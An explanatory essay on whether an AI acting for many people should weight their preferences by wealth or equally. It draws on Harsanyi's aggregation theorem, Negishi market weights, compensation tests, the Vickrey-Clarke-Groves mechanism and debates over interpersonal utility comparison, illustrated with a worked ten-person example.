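# Whose Values Should an AI Serve? Weighting People by Wealth or Equally

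## One objective for people who disagree

An AI system often acts for several people at once, and they often want different things. The Stanford textbook chapter *Aggregation* gives examples: the raters who help train a language model disagree about which of two answers is better, a recommender system has to suit millions of users, and a family asks an assistant to plan a shared vacation. Each system needs a rule for deciding whose preferences to satisfy when they conflict.

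Two families of rules can combine people's preferences into one objective. Wealth weighting counts a preference in proportion to what its holder would pay to have it met, as in a market, so richer people have more influence. Under equal standing, no one's preferences count for more because of who they are or what they own. This can mean equal weights, equal votes, equal budgets or an equal say in an agreement. To compare the two families precisely, we need a way to express how much a person wants something as a number, and a way to combine those numbers across people.

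### Preferences as numbers

A ranking doesn't show how much someone prefers one option to another. Someone who likes bananas best, strawberries next and coconuts least might find strawberries nearly as good as bananas or barely better than coconuts. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) use this example in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* to explain the standard solution, which is to look at preferences between gambles. The person chooses between a strawberry for certain and a gamble that yields a banana with probability *p* and a coconut otherwise. If the coconut has a value of 0 and the banana a value of 1, the strawberry's value is the *p* at which the person is indifferent between the two options. A value of 0.5 puts the strawberry halfway between the other fruits, while a value of 0.1 puts it close to the coconut.

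Repeating the exercise for every outcome produces a utility function: a set of numbers that represent one person's preferences, including preferences over gambles. The utility of a gamble is then its expected utility, meaning the utility of each possible outcome times its probability, added up. (The choice of coconut and banana as 0 and 1 was arbitrary, and other endpoints would give a different zero and unit that fit the same person equally well.)

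A utility function can describe someone's choices between gambles only if those choices obey four axioms. The person can compare any two gambles. The comparisons never run in a circle. Mixing the same chance of some third prospect into both gambles does not change which one the person prefers. And no outcome is so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else. Real people break these axioms fairly often. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point to framing effects, loss aversion and the misjudging of very high and very low probabilities, and they doubt that a single number can capture what people value. A utility function is therefore an idealization, though nearly everyone in this debate starts from it.

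### What an extra dollar is worth

The outcomes that matter most here involve money. The marginal utility of money is the utility a person gains from one more unit of it, and economists usually assume that it falls as wealth rises. The mathematician Daniel Bernoulli, in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*, a work of 1738, held that a poor man generally gets more utility than a rich man from an equal gain, while allowing that circumstances can make exceptions. He also proposed a specific curve, on which the utility of a small gain is inversely proportional to what the person already owns. Adding up such gains gives the logarithm:

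u = ln(wealth), so one more dollar adds about 1/wealth.

For a person with 10,000 dollars, an extra dollar adds 0.0001 to utility. For a person with 1,000,000 dollars, it adds 0.000001, a hundredth as much. Doubling a person's wealth adds the same utility, about 0.69, however much they start with.

Survey data fit this shape reasonably well. In *The Easterlin Paradox at 50*, Oparina, Clark and Layard (2026) used Gallup polls from more than 150 countries between 2009 and 2019, in which people rated their lives on a ladder from 0 to 10. They found that, other things equal, people with twice the income rated their lives about 0.3 points higher. Layard, Mayraz and Nickell (2007) estimated that marginal utility falls by 1.24 percent for each 1 percent rise in income, slightly faster than the 1 percent a logarithm implies. If two people's incomes differ a hundredfold, a dollar is worth 100 times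 as much to the poorer one under the logarithm and about 300 times as much under the steeper estimate. Both studies measure reported happiness, which need not match the numbers inferred from a person's choices between gambles, so they support the general shape of the curve better than they support any exact figure.

### Harsanyi's theorem

With a utility function for each of *n* people, one can build an aggregate objective, the single function that an AI maximizes on behalf of all of them:

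W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

Here u₁ is the first person's utility and w₁ is that person's welfare weight, the number that multiplies u₁ in the sum.

Adding is only one way to combine numbers. One could multiply the utilities, or look only at the worst-off person. The economist John Harsanyi gave an argument for the sum in 1955, and it rests on surprisingly little. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out the assumptions for a ranking of what is better overall; Zhi-Xuan and colleagues put an AI system's preferences in the same place. In that form they are:

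1. Each person's preferences over gambles obey the axioms of expected utility.
2. The AI's preferences over gambles obey them too.
3. If everyone finds one gamble at least as good as another, so does the AI; if, besides, at least one person finds it better, the AI prefers it.

The last assumption requires the AI to favor every Pareto improvement, a change that makes someone better off and no one worse off. Each person judges the change by their own preferences, before anyone knows how the gamble will turn out. Together, the assumptions imply that the AI must rank gambles by the expected value of a weighted sum W, with every weight above zero.

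A small case shows where the plus sign comes from. Ann wants an apple, Bob wants a strawberry, and neither cares what the other gets. Compare two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives both of them their fruit and tails gives them nothing. In the second, heads gives Ann her apple and tails gives Bob his strawberry. Ann has an even chance of her apple in both tosses, and Bob has an even chance of his strawberry, so both are indifferent and the AI has to be indifferent as well. Since the AI values a gamble at its expected value,

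½W(both) + ½W(neither) = ½W(Ann only) + ½W(Bob only).

If we set W(neither) to zero, the value of serving both people equals the value of serving Ann plus the value of serving Bob. When only Ann's fruit is at stake, Bob has no preference, so the AI must rank gambles exactly as Ann does. W(Ann only) is therefore her utility times a positive number, which is her weight.

An AI that dislikes unequal outcomes for their own sake prefers the first toss, in which Ann and Bob end up alike. If the fruit in the second toss is slightly bigger, Ann and Bob both prefer the second toss, but an AI that dislikes inequality strongly enough still picks the first. The forum post *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applied this to coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a proposal that a single AI should pursue what humanity would want on reflection. It warned people who dislike adding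 up utilities that any other rule can lead such an AI to a choice that is worse for everybody. Some philosophers accept that consequence. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk cite critics who would respect unanimity when outcomes are certain but not over gambles, and others who reject the expected-utility axioms for moral judgments. So the theorem does not force anyone to add up utilities, but those who refuse must reject one of its assumptions.

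Harsanyi's original proof had a gap, which prompted a series of replacement proofs, as *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) recounts. The theorem also requires people to share the same beliefs about probabilities, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note. Otherwise Ann and Bob might both welcome a bet on tomorrow's weather only because one of them is wrong about it, and their agreement would be poor guidance for the AI. Pivato, in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, distinguishes between versions of the third assumption. If the AI only has to be indifferent whenever everyone else is, some weights could be negative, and the AI would work against the people who had them. Pivato also states that if each person has some matter that concerns them alone, the ratios between the weights are fixed, though all the weights can be doubled without changing anything.

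The theorem leaves those ratios open. An AI that gives everyone a weight of 1 satisfies all three assumptions, and so does an AI that gives its owner a weight of 1,000 and everyone else a weight of 1. Greaves accepts that Harsanyi established at most a weighted sum, and *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) makes the related point that no such theorem can guarantee equal weights unless the scale of each person's utility already has a meaning. Harsanyi did believe in equal weights, but he based this on a separate argument about what someone with an equal chance of being anybody would choose. A defender of markets and a defender of equality can therefore both accept the theorem and still disagree about every weight in the formula.

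### Does anyone have to choose the weights?

The choice of weights matters most when a single AI has wide power. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe such a system, a "singleton", that infers the preferences of all humans, estimates an overall objective from them and optimizes it. If that system decides where water goes or which disease to work on first, no outside process corrects its priorities, so its designers have to supply the weights, whether or not they intend to.

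In a world of many AIs, each serving a paying user, nobody writes down a w. One person's AI negotiates with another's, buys from it or competes with it, and prices, contracts and laws settle the conflicts much as they do now. Wealth still matters a great deal, because a person who can pay for more AI labor gets more done, but the weighting comes from existing markets rather than from a programmer.

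Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the second picture is the realistic one and that nobody will build an impartial planner. Every developer with a real chance of building one has other incentives, because it must raise capital and answer to the government of the country where it is based. They think an attempt would more likely end with the creators imposing their values on everyone else. They also argue from economics that central planning requires enormous amounts of information and computation, while decentralized markets can in some cases reach good outcomes with exponentially fewer resources. They propose instead a variety of AI systems, each bound by norms that the affected people negotiate for its particular role, much as a self-driving car follows the rules of the road.

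The argument from incentives is the stronger of the two. A company has little reason to count strangers the same as customers, and Harsanyi's theorem doesn't give it one. The argument from computation is weaker because an AI could leave most production to markets and still need an aggregate objective for the decisions that markets handle badly.

But the question of how to weight people arises even without a singleton. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that when raters disagree, training one model on their pooled judgments merges their conflicting preferences and fixes the trade-offs between them, usually without making those trade-offs visible. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) likewise starts from the premise that aligning any algorithm whose decisions affect more than one person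 is a problem of collective choice. Its test cases include kidney allocation and the distribution of charitable food. An algorithm that ranks patients for a kidney decides whose need comes first, though its power is far narrower than a world government's. Negotiated norms raise the same problem, since some people do better under a norm's terms than others. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves acknowledge that separate AIs are a satisfactory answer only while each one does little harm to outsiders.

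These systems apply "weights" in a slightly loose sense. Few of them calculate anything like W, and their decisions over a year might not fit any single set of weights. But each decision that favors some people over others fits only certain ratios of weights, so the choice of ratio matters in practice even for systems that are far from being a singleton.

### Ten people and two options

Suppose one AI serves ten people: one rich person with $1,000,000 and nine poor people with $10,000 each. Each person's utility is the logarithm of their wealth plus the effect of the AI's action. The AI can carry out only one of two options. Option A adds 0.01 to the rich person's utility, and option B adds 0.05 to each poor person's utility. Neither option affects anyone else.

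| | Wealth in dollars | Utility beforehand | Gain from A | Gain from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rich person | 1,000,000 | 13.82 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Each of the nine poor people | 10,000 | 9.21 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Sum with all weights at 1 | | 96.71 | 0.01 | 0.45 |

Neither option is a Pareto improvement on the other, since switching from A to B makes the rich person worse off and switching back makes the other nine worse off. Unanimity therefore can't decide between them. People's starting utilities don't affect the comparison, because they are the same under both options. With every weight at 1, the total gain is 0.45 under B and 0.01 under A, so the AI chooses B. If the nine poor people keep a weight of 1, the rich person would need a weight above 45 for the AI to choose A.

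A market in which the ten people bid for the option they want chooses A.

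## How a market weighs preferences

To see why A wins, we need everyone's bid. Willingness to pay is the most money a person would give up to get an outcome. For the rich person, it is the payment x that exactly cancels the gain from option A:

ln(1,000,000 − x) + 0.01 = ln(1,000,000)

This makes x about 9,950 dollars. The same calculation gives about 488 dollars for a poor person who wants option B, or 4,389 dollars for all nine together. The rich person outbids them by more than two to one, although B adds 45 times as much total utility.

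Willingness to accept is the least money a person would take to give an outcome up. It comes out slightly higher for everyone:

| | Would pay at most | Would accept at least |
|---|---|---|
| The rich person, for A | 9,950 | 10,050 |
| One poor person, for B | 488 | 513 |
| Nine poor people, for B | 4,389 | 4,614 |

Willingness to pay and willingness to accept differ because a dollar matters more to people when they are poorer, and paying makes them poorer while receiving money makes them richer. The two figures are close here because the stakes are small compared with what people own. Willingness to pay is also limited by what a person has, while willingness to accept has no upper limit.

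### Paid and unpaid compensation

Economists have long used these sums to judge reforms that help some people and hurt others. Feldman's *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* describes the test that Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939, under which a change is an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Kaldor's example was the repeal of the English Corn Laws in 1846, which harmed landowners and helped people who bought bread. He thought that whether to compensate the landowners was a political question on which economists had no special authority.

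The test was attractive because asking whether the winners could compensate the losers seemed to require only money amounts, not welfare weights. In *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, Hicks (1939) objected that nobody can add up different people's satisfactions without weighting them, and that there is no relevant reason to prefer one system of weights, even equal weights, to another.

In the ten-person example, a switch from B to A passes the test. The rich person would pay up to 9,950 dollars for it, and the nine poor people would accept 4,614 dollars in total. If the rich person actually pays each of them 513 dollars, the nine do as well as under B, and the rich person does better. If the rich person pays slightly more, all ten prefer the deal to B. The deal is then a Pareto improvement, so an AI that meets Harsanyi's assumptions must favor it whatever its weights are. Even with every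 weight at 1, the total gain rises from 0.45 under B to about 0.455 under the deal.

If the AI switches to A and nobody pays, each poor person loses the 0.05 that B would have brought, and the total gain falls to 0.01. The test's result is the same with or without payment, because it depends only on whether compensation is possible. Hicks recognized this danger, writing that past reforms had usually gone ahead without compensation and that economic progress had left behind "a roll of victims". He did not think that losers should always get compensation, but he urged economists to consider each reform together with some way of paying for its damage, and to count any production lost because of the payments.

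Compensation also protects the nine only if they would get B without a deal. If they would get A instead, they would have to pay the rich person to accept B. The rich person wants 10,050 dollars and the nine would pay at most 4,389, so A goes ahead and the nine receive no compensation, even though every trade is voluntary.

### A test that can favor both options

The test at least gives a consistent answer about these ten people, since the switch from B to A passes and the switch from A to B fails. Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that the test isn't always consistent. *Scitovsky Reversals and Practical Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Just, Schmitz and Zerbe, 2012) discusses an example from the legal philosopher Jules Coleman. A man and a woman both prefer one unit of wheat and one of cotton to two units of either. A wheat plan gives the man two units of wheat and the woman one of cotton, while a cotton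 plan gives him one unit of wheat and her two of cotton.

A switch from the wheat plan to the cotton plan passes the test because the woman could give the man one of her two units of cotton. He would then have one unit of each good, which he prefers to two of wheat, and she would still have the one unit of cotton she had under the wheat plan. Switching back also passes, because the man could give the woman one of his two units of wheat. She would then have one of each, which she prefers to two of cotton, and he would still have the one unit of wheat he had under the cotton plan. An AI that applied the test without requiring anyone to hand over the goods could switch back and forth between the plans forever.

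Scitovsky's remedy, as Feldman recounts, was to require that a change pass the test and that reversing it fail. Paul Samuelson replied in 1950 that even this stricter test depends too much on how each plan happens to divide the goods. He wanted a plan to count as better only if it came out ahead under every way of dividing what it produces.

Just and colleagues think critics have made too much of these reversals, and give a short proof for the case where the economy's production possibilities stay the same. A change passes if the sum of everyone's willingness to pay for it, counting losers' amounts as negative, is above zero, and reversing it passes if the corresponding sum of willingness to accept is below zero. For goods that people want more of as they get richer, nobody's willingness to accept is lower than their willingness to pay, so the two conditions can't both hold. Reversals can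 still occur when a project lets the economy produce more of one good and less of another, but they disappear if the winners actually compensate the losers.

The proof assumes that the goods each plan gives each person are fixed. Feldman describes a different problem, which Robin Boadway found in 1974. If a change alters relative prices and people adjust what they buy, the summed money gains can be positive both for making the change and for reversing it. Later work showed that this is common. The sums are reliable when relative prices don't change, as when an assistant picks a family's vacation. They are less reliable for a system that allocates a country's water.

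### The weights behind the prices

When the winners compensate the losers, everyone accepts the change, so Hicks's hope of avoiding weights is justified. Without compensation, comparing dollar amounts still weights people. For a small gain, a person's willingness to pay is roughly the gain in utility divided by their marginal utility of money. The rich person would pay about 0.01 / 0.000001 = 10,000 dollars, and each poor person about 0.05 / 0.0001 = 500 dollars, or 4,500 for all nine. (The exact figures in the table lie on either side of these.) Adding up willingness to pay therefore amounts to adding up utility gains, weighting each person's by one over their marginal utility of money.

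In a competitive equilibrium, people buy the best goods they can afford, firms make as much profit as they can, supply matches demand, and nobody is powerful enough to influence prices. In *Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy* (1960), the economist Takashi Negishi proved that this outcome maximizes a weighted sum of people's utilities, where each person's weight is one over their marginal utility of money. These are called Negishi weights.

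*The Market's Social Welfare Function* (DeLong, 2003) derives the weights with a thought experiment. Here μ is a person's marginal utility of money, w is the person's weight, and p is the price of a loaf of bread.

1. Ann buys bread until another dollar spent on it is worth exactly as much to her as a dollar spent on anything else. One more loaf therefore adds p × μ(Ann) to her utility. Bob faces the same price, so one more loaf adds p × μ(Bob) to his.
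2. Suppose that the market outcome maximizes some weighted sum W. Move a tiny amount of bread from Ann to Bob. Per loaf, W changes by w(Bob) × p × μ(Bob) − w(Ann) × p × μ(Ann).
3. If this change were positive, the transfer would increase W. If it were negative, a transfer from Bob to Ann would. At a maximum neither is possible, so the change must be zero.
4. The price cancels, which leaves w(Ann) × μ(Ann) = w(Bob) × μ(Bob).

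The same equation holds for every pair of people, so each weight must be proportional to 1/μ.

This argument shows which weights the market must use if it maximizes a weighted sum. To show that it does maximize one, suppose someone reshuffles the goods and Ann ends up with goods that cost d dollars more at market prices. Because her marginal utility falls as she gets more, her utility rises by at most d × μ(Ann). Her weight is 1/μ(Ann), so her weighted gain is at most d. If her new goods cost less, d is negative, and her weighted loss is at least as large as the drop in cost. Adding these changes over everyone shows that the change in W is at most the change in the dollar value of all goods. That value can't rise, because firms already produce the most valuable mix at those prices, so no reshuffling can increase W.

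The first welfare theorem, that no Pareto improvement on a competitive equilibrium is possible, follows directly, because any such improvement would increase W. Blaug, in *The Fundamental Theorems of Modern Welfare Economics, Historically Contemplated*, lists the usual exceptions, including side effects on outsiders, public goods, economies of scale and imperfect information. Goeree (2023), in *Yquilibrium*, adds markets such as spectrum auctions, where licenses can be worth more together than apart and an equilibrium may not exist.

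Negishi's proof shows where the weights come from. It starts with arbitrary weights and finds the allocation that maximizes the weighted sum. Supply already matches demand and firms maximize profit, but some people receive more goods than their property and share of profits would pay for, and others receive less. Negishi lowers the weight of anyone who is over budget and raises the weight of anyone with money to spare. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that some set of weights balances every budget. What people own therefore determines how much they count. If a government moved land or shares from one person to another, weight would shift to the recipient too, which is why some economists propose markets in which everyone starts with the same budget.

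With logarithmic utility, a person's Negishi weight is their wealth, so the rich person in the example counts 100 times as much as each poor person. A and B tie at a weight of 45, so A wins. With the steeper curve that Layard and colleagues estimated, the rich person would count about 300 times as much as each poor person.

A market would produce the same outcome whichever curve was right. Doubling all the numbers in Ann's utility function doubles her marginal utility of money and halves her weight, so the product of weight and utility stays the same. Negishi's result therefore needs no interpersonal comparison, meaning no judgment that one person's gain is larger than another's. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short commentary on Negishi's paper, concludes that the people with the least need for goods get the greatest weight. This natural reading does require such a comparison, because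 it assumes that the rich person's low marginal utility of money reflects a real difference in need, which prices alone can't establish.

### Weights for the whole world

A global AI that used these weights would start from a very unequal distribution. The World Inequality Lab's *Global Economic Inequality* (2025) estimates that the richest 1 percent of adults own 37 percent of the world's wealth and the richest 10 percent own three-quarters. The poorer half, about 2.8 billion adults, own 2 percent. Under the logarithm, a group's share of the total weight equals its share of total wealth, so the top 1 percent would have more than eighteen times the influence of the poorer half.

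According to the World Inequality Lab's *Executive Summary* (2025), the richest 0.001 percent, about 56,000 adults, own three times as much as the poorer half, and their share of the world's wealth has grown from almost 4 percent in 1995 to over 6 percent. If preferences were weighted by wealth, this group's combined weight would have grown by half over those thirty years, even if nobody's preferences had changed. Bloomberg's *World's Rich Own Triple The Wealth Of Poorest Half, Study Finds* (2025) reports average wealth of almost 1 billion euros in this group and about 6,500 euros in the poorer half. At those averages, one member of the richest group would count about 150,000 times as much as one person in the poorer half.

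Net wealth probably exaggerates the gap in spending power, since someone with a salary and no savings can still buy things. An example model from GAMS (2009), a maker of modeling software, uses a person's income as their Negishi weight instead. Based on World Inequality Lab figures, the richest tenth of the world's adults would then hold 53 percent of the weight and the poorer half 8 percent. The average member of the richest tenth would count about 31 times as much as the average person in the poorer half, compared with about 150 times using wealth, so either measure would leave billions of people with little say.

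### Bidding for a shared decision

Ordinary markets handle choices like the one between A and B badly, because the AI's decision is a public good. If it carries out B, all nine poor people benefit whether or not they have paid, so each has a reason to pay nothing and hope the other eight cover the cost. An AI that merely asks people how much they care has the opposite problem, because they can exaggerate without paying anything.

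The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism solves both problems by charging people for the effect of their reports on others. In the version for shared decisions, called the pivotal mechanism, each person reports how much their favored option is worth to them in dollars, and the AI carries out the option with the larger total. If the result would have been different without someone's report, that person pays the amount that the others lost because of the change.

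In the example, A gets 9,950 dollars and B gets 4,389, so the AI carries out A. Without the rich person it would have carried out B, so the rich person pays 4,389 dollars, the value that the nine others lose. Leaving out any one poor person wouldn't change the AI's choice, so the poor people pay nothing.

The rich person can't gain by lying, because the price depends only on what the others report. If the rich person claimed only 4,000 dollars, B would win, and the rich person would miss getting something worth 9,950 dollars for 4,389. Exaggerating changes the result only when the others' total is above 9,950. If they had reported 12,000 dollars for B, the rich person could win by claiming 13,000, but would then pay 12,000 for something worth 9,950.

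If the AI promised to split the 4,389 dollars equally among the nine people who lost, everyone who expected to lose would have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose one of the nine claims B is worth 5,000 dollars instead of 488. B's total rises to 8,902, which is still below 9,950, so A still wins. But the rich person now pays 8,902 dollars, and each of the nine receives 989 dollars instead of 488. The AI can avoid this problem by paying each person a rebate that doesn't depend on that person's own report, but such rebates usually can't return all of the money. The rest has to go to someone with no stake in the decision. If it went to the company that runs the AI, the company would profit from its users' disagreements.

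An AI could reach A in three ways that leave people in quite different positions. In an actual trade, the rich person buys the consent of the other nine. With simulated payment, the AI estimates what everyone would pay and acts on the estimate, but nobody pays. With bidding, the AI runs the pivotal mechanism.

| | Rich person's gain | Each poor person's gain | Money paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option B | 0 | 0.05 | None |
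| A by actual trade, at the lowest price the nine accept | 0.0054 | 0.05 | 4,614, to the nine |
| A by simulated payment | 0.01 | 0 | None |
| A by bidding | 0.0056 | 0 | 4,389, to an outsider |

Bidding costs the rich person nearly as much as a trade would, yet the poor people end up no better off than with simulated payment. Unlike simulated payment, bidding gives people a reason to report honestly, but only if they act separately. If two of the poor people secretly agree to claim 10,000 dollars each, B's total is 23,414. Removing either person's claim would leave 13,414, which is still enough to beat A, so neither claim alone changes the result and neither person pays anything. One user with two accounts could do the same.

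The standard theory of the mechanism also assumes that each option is worth a fixed number of dollars to each person, however much the person owns or has to pay. Economists call such preferences quasilinear. Goeree notes that this assumption is common in work on auctions but calls it quite restrictive, because it rules out any effect of income on what people would pay. If it were true, a person's marginal utility of money would not fall as they got richer, so wealth would give them no reason to bid more. The assumption is nearly harmless when the stakes are small, as with A and B, where willingness to pay and willingness to accept differ by a few percent.

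With larger stakes, the result can depend on whether the AI asks what people would pay for their favored option or what they would accept to give it up. Suppose A would add 0.1 to the rich person's utility and B would add 1 to each poor person's. The rich person would pay up to 95,163 dollars for A, while the nine poor people would bid 56,891 in all for B. Together they own only 90,000, so they would lose the auction even if B would save their lives. If the AI instead asks how much people would need to be paid to give up their favored option, the rich person's answer is 105,171 dollars and the poor people's answers add up to 154,645, so B wins. Everyone's preferences and wealth are the same in both cases. The designer has to decide on grounds other than the bids whether people must buy the outcome they want or already have a claim to it.

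## Can one person's utility be compared with another's?

With every weight at 1, the sum of utilities favors B over A by 0.45 to 0.01. That result depends on which numbers represent the rich person's preferences. If we multiply the rich person's utility function by 100, option A adds 1.0 instead of 0.01, and the sum favors A by 1.0 to 0.45. The rich person still makes the same choices, and still bids 9,950 dollars for A, because multiplying every number by 100 doesn't change the order of any outcomes or gambles.

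Even if an AI watched the rich person for a lifetime, any choice that fit one set of numbers would also fit the other. Giving the larger numbers a weight of 1 is the same as giving the smaller ones a weight of 100, so choices alone can't determine the weights. Researchers face this problem whenever they try to add up preferences measured one person at a time. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) averages stakeholders' utility functions, but only after putting them on a common scale, which the researchers have to choose.

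### Levels and gains

"Ann is better off than Bob" compares levels of utility. "Ann would gain twice as much as Bob would lose" compares gains. List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, defines the two separately, because either can make sense without the other. A utilitarian sum needs only comparisons of gains. Maximin, the rule of choosing whatever is best for the person who ends up worst off, needs comparisons of levels. The ten-person example shows the difference if we alter the rich person's numbers in two ways, neither of which affects that person's choices:

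| Rich person's utility | Equal-weight sum chooses | Maximin chooses |
|---|---|---|
| As before, 13.82 | B | B |
| Multiplied by 100, 1,382 | A | B |
| Lowered by 10, 3.82 | B | A |

Subtracting 10 from the rich person's utility puts it below the poor people's 9.21, so maximin chooses A, which helps the rich person. The sum still favors B, because A still adds 0.01 and B still adds 0.45. Multiplying the rich person's utility by 100 instead makes the sum favor A but doesn't change maximin's original choice of B. Halving it would change that choice, because the rich person's utility would fall to 6.91.

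List adds a less familiar kind of comparison, based only on whether each person's utility is above or below a meaningful zero, such as the line between pleasure and pain.

### Why intensity isn't enough

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule could turn every possible set of individual rankings into one overall ranking. He wanted the rule to meet some modest conditions, which *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) states roughly as follows:

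- If everyone prefers one option to another, the overall ranking does too.
- The overall ranking of two options depends only on people's preferences between those two.
- No single person always gets their way.

Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule meets all of these conditions. One natural response is that rankings contain too little information. They show that the rich person prefers A and the poor people prefer B, but not how strongly. The economist Amartya Sen found in 1970 that adding the strength of each person's preferences doesn't help unless the rule can also compare one person's utility with another's.

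The reason is the second condition. Suppose the rich person's utility is 0.01 under A and 0 under B. Since the zero and the unit are arbitrary, 1 and 0 would describe the same person equally well, and so would 5,000 and 3. Any two numbers will do as long as the one for A is higher. Measuring how strongly the person prefers A requires a third option, for instance to see how big a risk of something worse they would take to get A instead of B. But under the second condition, the rule can't use third options when it ranks A against B. It can use only who prefers which, so Arrow's proof applies again.

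Adding up utilities meets all of Arrow's conditions once gains are comparable between people, and maximin meets them once levels are comparable. List tabulates eight combinations of what one might know about utilities. A rule that meets Arrow's conditions exists only for those that allow at least one of List's three kinds of comparison.

None of this contradicts Harsanyi's theorem, which concerns a single group of people with given preferences. Arrow wanted a rule that works for every group, and such a rule would have to specify how to determine the weights.

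### What evidence can show

The economist Lionel Robbins made the best-known case against comparisons in his *Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932). He was attacking a popular argument for redistribution, which infers from diminishing marginal utility that moving money from rich to poor raises total utility. Robbins accepted that marginal utility diminishes for any one person, but he denied that this tells us anything about two different people. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

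1. To settle a factual dispute about someone's mind, we can ask the person or observe the person's behavior.
2. If we disagree about what Ann prefers, either method will do.
3. If we disagree about whether Ann gets more satisfaction from an income of £1,000 than Bob gets from £2,000, neither will. Ann can't look into Bob's mind, and testing their blood would tell us only about their blood.
4. Comparing their satisfaction is therefore no part of science.

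Robbins imagined a visitor from another civilization who insists that members of his caste get ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of a lower caste. Robbins wrote that we could call this hateful but could not show that it was false. He didn't object to democracies assuming that people in similar circumstances are capable of equal satisfaction, as long as nobody presented the assumption as a scientific finding. He wrote that being told he was only as capable of satisfaction as his neighbor filled him with "unutterable fury", though he would accept it as a convenient assumption. In his 1938 comment *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, he called the practical implications of his dispute with other economists very slender. An article in Mises Wire points out that he didn't dismiss comparisons as meaningless in that comment, although later writers often attribute that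 view to him.

Robbins still had a large influence. Scarantino, in *On the Role of Values in Economic Science*, recounts that Kaldor had been Robbins's student and that Hicks was a young teacher in his department. In their compensation test of 1939, Kaldor and Hicks tried to give economic advice without the comparisons Robbins had ruled out.

List accepts that the evidence doesn't settle comparisons but denies that this makes them impossible. He borrows an example from the philosopher W. V. Quine, in which a linguist hears people say "Gavagai!" whenever a rabbit appears. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and if the linguist adjusts the rest of the dictionary to match, no observation will rule out the odder translation. People still translate, by choosing the simpler scheme. If comparing satisfaction is no more problematic than translating a language, step 4 is a weak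 reason to give up on comparisons.

Harsanyi had defended a similar preference for simplicity in 1955. He argued that if two people have similar preferences and react similarly, a hidden difference between their feelings is "a completely gratuitous hypothesis", and we should assume that similar situations give them the same utility. This is a good answer to the man from the higher caste. If his caste behaves like everyone else in every observable way, he has given no reason to believe in the tenfold difference.

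The argument assumes that feelings produce outward signs at the same rate in everyone, which no observation supports. As List explains, we could multiply Ann's utility by 10 and suppose that each unit shows up a tenth as strongly in her face and brain, and everything we observe would fit just as well. The philosopher Donald Davidson described the skeptic as holding that we have no scientific reason to assume anything here, whether that people are alike or that they differ.

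A more practical difficulty is that Harsanyi's argument covers only people who are alike. It supports choosing B for the ten people in the example, who all have the same logarithmic curve, but it gives much less help in comparing a monk with a gambler. Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, favors a unit that could apply to both, the smallest increase in happiness a person can notice. But someone who notices finer differences would have more units between misery and bliss, and we would still have to decide whether each of those units matters as much as anyone else's.

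### Comparing preferences instead of feelings

Perhaps utilities can be compared by judging which person it would be better to be, rather than by comparing feelings. Arrow wrote in 1951 that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning", but in a later edition of the same book he discussed judgments of this kind, which he called extended sympathy. Someone asks whether it would be better to be Ann under one option or Bob under another, where being Bob includes having Bob's tastes and abilities. A person who answers such questions for everyone and every option produces a single ranking of lives, and so compares people's levels of utility.

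The philosopher Daniel Hausman objected in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (1995) that it isn't clear whose preference between being Ann and being Bob is supposed to count. Whether Ann is better off than Bob shouldn't depend on what a bystander prefers. The bystander might want to be Bob because Bob is nobler, which has nothing to do with who is better off. If the bystander would rather be Ann because Ann seems better off, the preference depends on the comparison and so can't justify it. Ten people would also probably rank lives in ten different ways, and an AI would then have to combine their rankings.

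Hausman's own argument concerns the idea that people are well off to the extent that they get what they prefer. Weintraub, in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons: A Critical Note*, sets it out in three premises:

1. The only way to compare how well people's preferences are satisfied is to give everyone's best outcome a 1 and everyone's worst outcome a 0.
2. That rule is unfair.
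3. A theory of well-being that doesn't allow ethically acceptable comparisons is untenable.

Hausman concludes that well-being isn't preference satisfaction. He supports the first premise by taking the theory literally. If Ann and Bob are each at the very bottom of their own rankings, neither has any preference satisfied, so Ann can't have less preference satisfaction than Bob. Anyone who thinks Ann's worst outcome is worse than Bob's must be judging by something other than preference satisfaction, such as pain. By the same reasoning, Ann and Bob are equal when each is at the top of their own ranking.

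The rule works only if a person's scale has a top and a bottom. The logarithm has neither, so Hausman would say that the rich and poor people's preferences in the example can't be compared unless something limits the scale. The rule also implies that people who can imagine greater bliss are worse off, because their actual lives are lower on a longer scale. Hausman accepts this odd result, but takes it as evidence against the preference theory, not against his way of comparing.

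Weintraub thinks that the arguments for the first premise fail and that the third premise would also undermine other plausible theories. The objection to the third premise looks more serious. As List showed, a theory that equates well-being with felt happiness also has to compare different people's feelings using an assumption that evidence can't confirm. If difficulty in making comparisons is enough reason to reject a theory of well-being, it is hard to see which theory we could keep.

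### Comparisons as value judgments

Robbins held that ranking Ann's preference above Bob's in importance is a value judgment and so should be kept out of economics. An AI's designers, however, could make that judgment openly. In one method List describes, they would pick two situations, such as deprivation and plenty, and decide that moving from one to the other counts as the same gain for everybody. Each person's preferences over gambles would then place every other outcome on the same scale.

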